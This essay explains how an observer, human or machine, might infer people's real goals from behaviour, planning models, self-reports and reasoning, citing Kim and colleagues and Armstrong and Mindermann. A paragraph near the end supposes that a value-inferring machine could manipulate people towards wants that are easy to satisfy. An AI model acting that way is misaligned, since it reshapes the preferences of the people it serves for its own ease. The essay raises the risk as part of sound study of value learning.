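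An observer can also require one planner to explain the man's behaviour across many tasks. Suppose the bakery at the end of the left path moves to the right path, and the man starts going right. A planner that always goes left no longer fits, but one that always goes to bakeries still does, whatever the man wants. A planner that always picks the worst option also fits, if the man hates bakeries. If he then reaches a goal an experimenter assigned him, this rules out both of these planners, provided he uses the same planner throughout. Many tasks and assigned goals are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

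People don't plan the same way everywhere. Their estimated search budgets change with practice and with the problem. An observer that allows for these changes can attribute more of the behaviour to the planner and less to what the person wants.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model people as planning a different distance ahead in each situation. They tested the method on 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated motorway. It correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes people plan over the whole task. The two methods inferred consistent reward functions, so the better planner model improved the predictions without giving new evidence about whether the inferred reward was right.

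### People's own reports

The easiest way to find out whether the woman wanted the toolbox is to ask her. This works well for everyday goals, and the observer may learn more from one honest answer than from watching her walk down the corridor many times. But answering is also behaviour, so the observer needs an assumption about how answers relate to wants. A polite employee may say that she was on her way to her post even if she wanted the toolbox.

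People's reports are less reliable for deeper values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In a study of choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People also tend not to notice their own biases, so they may sincerely describe a mistake as something they wanted.

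Some self-reports are better evidence about a person's planner than about their goal. Kim and colleagues found that measures based on how far ahead pedestrians and drivers looked correlated with how anxious or impulsive they said they were. This suggests that the measures reflect something real about a person, but it doesn't show what these people were trying to achieve.

An observer trying to infer people's real values can also change the result by influencing those people. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising, which gets people to buy a product and may then lead a machine to infer that they really like it. A machine that assigns even a small probability to this conclusion might judge it worth pushing people towards wants that are easy to satisfy. In an experiment with assigned goals, the experimenter could see that the machine had led the players away from their goal.

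An observer who could see how the person reasons would have more evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player, also called Alice, has a hand that loses to only one hand Bob could hold, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

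Alice's action is the same in both cases, but her goals are opposite. If she were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. The observer would still have to know that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.
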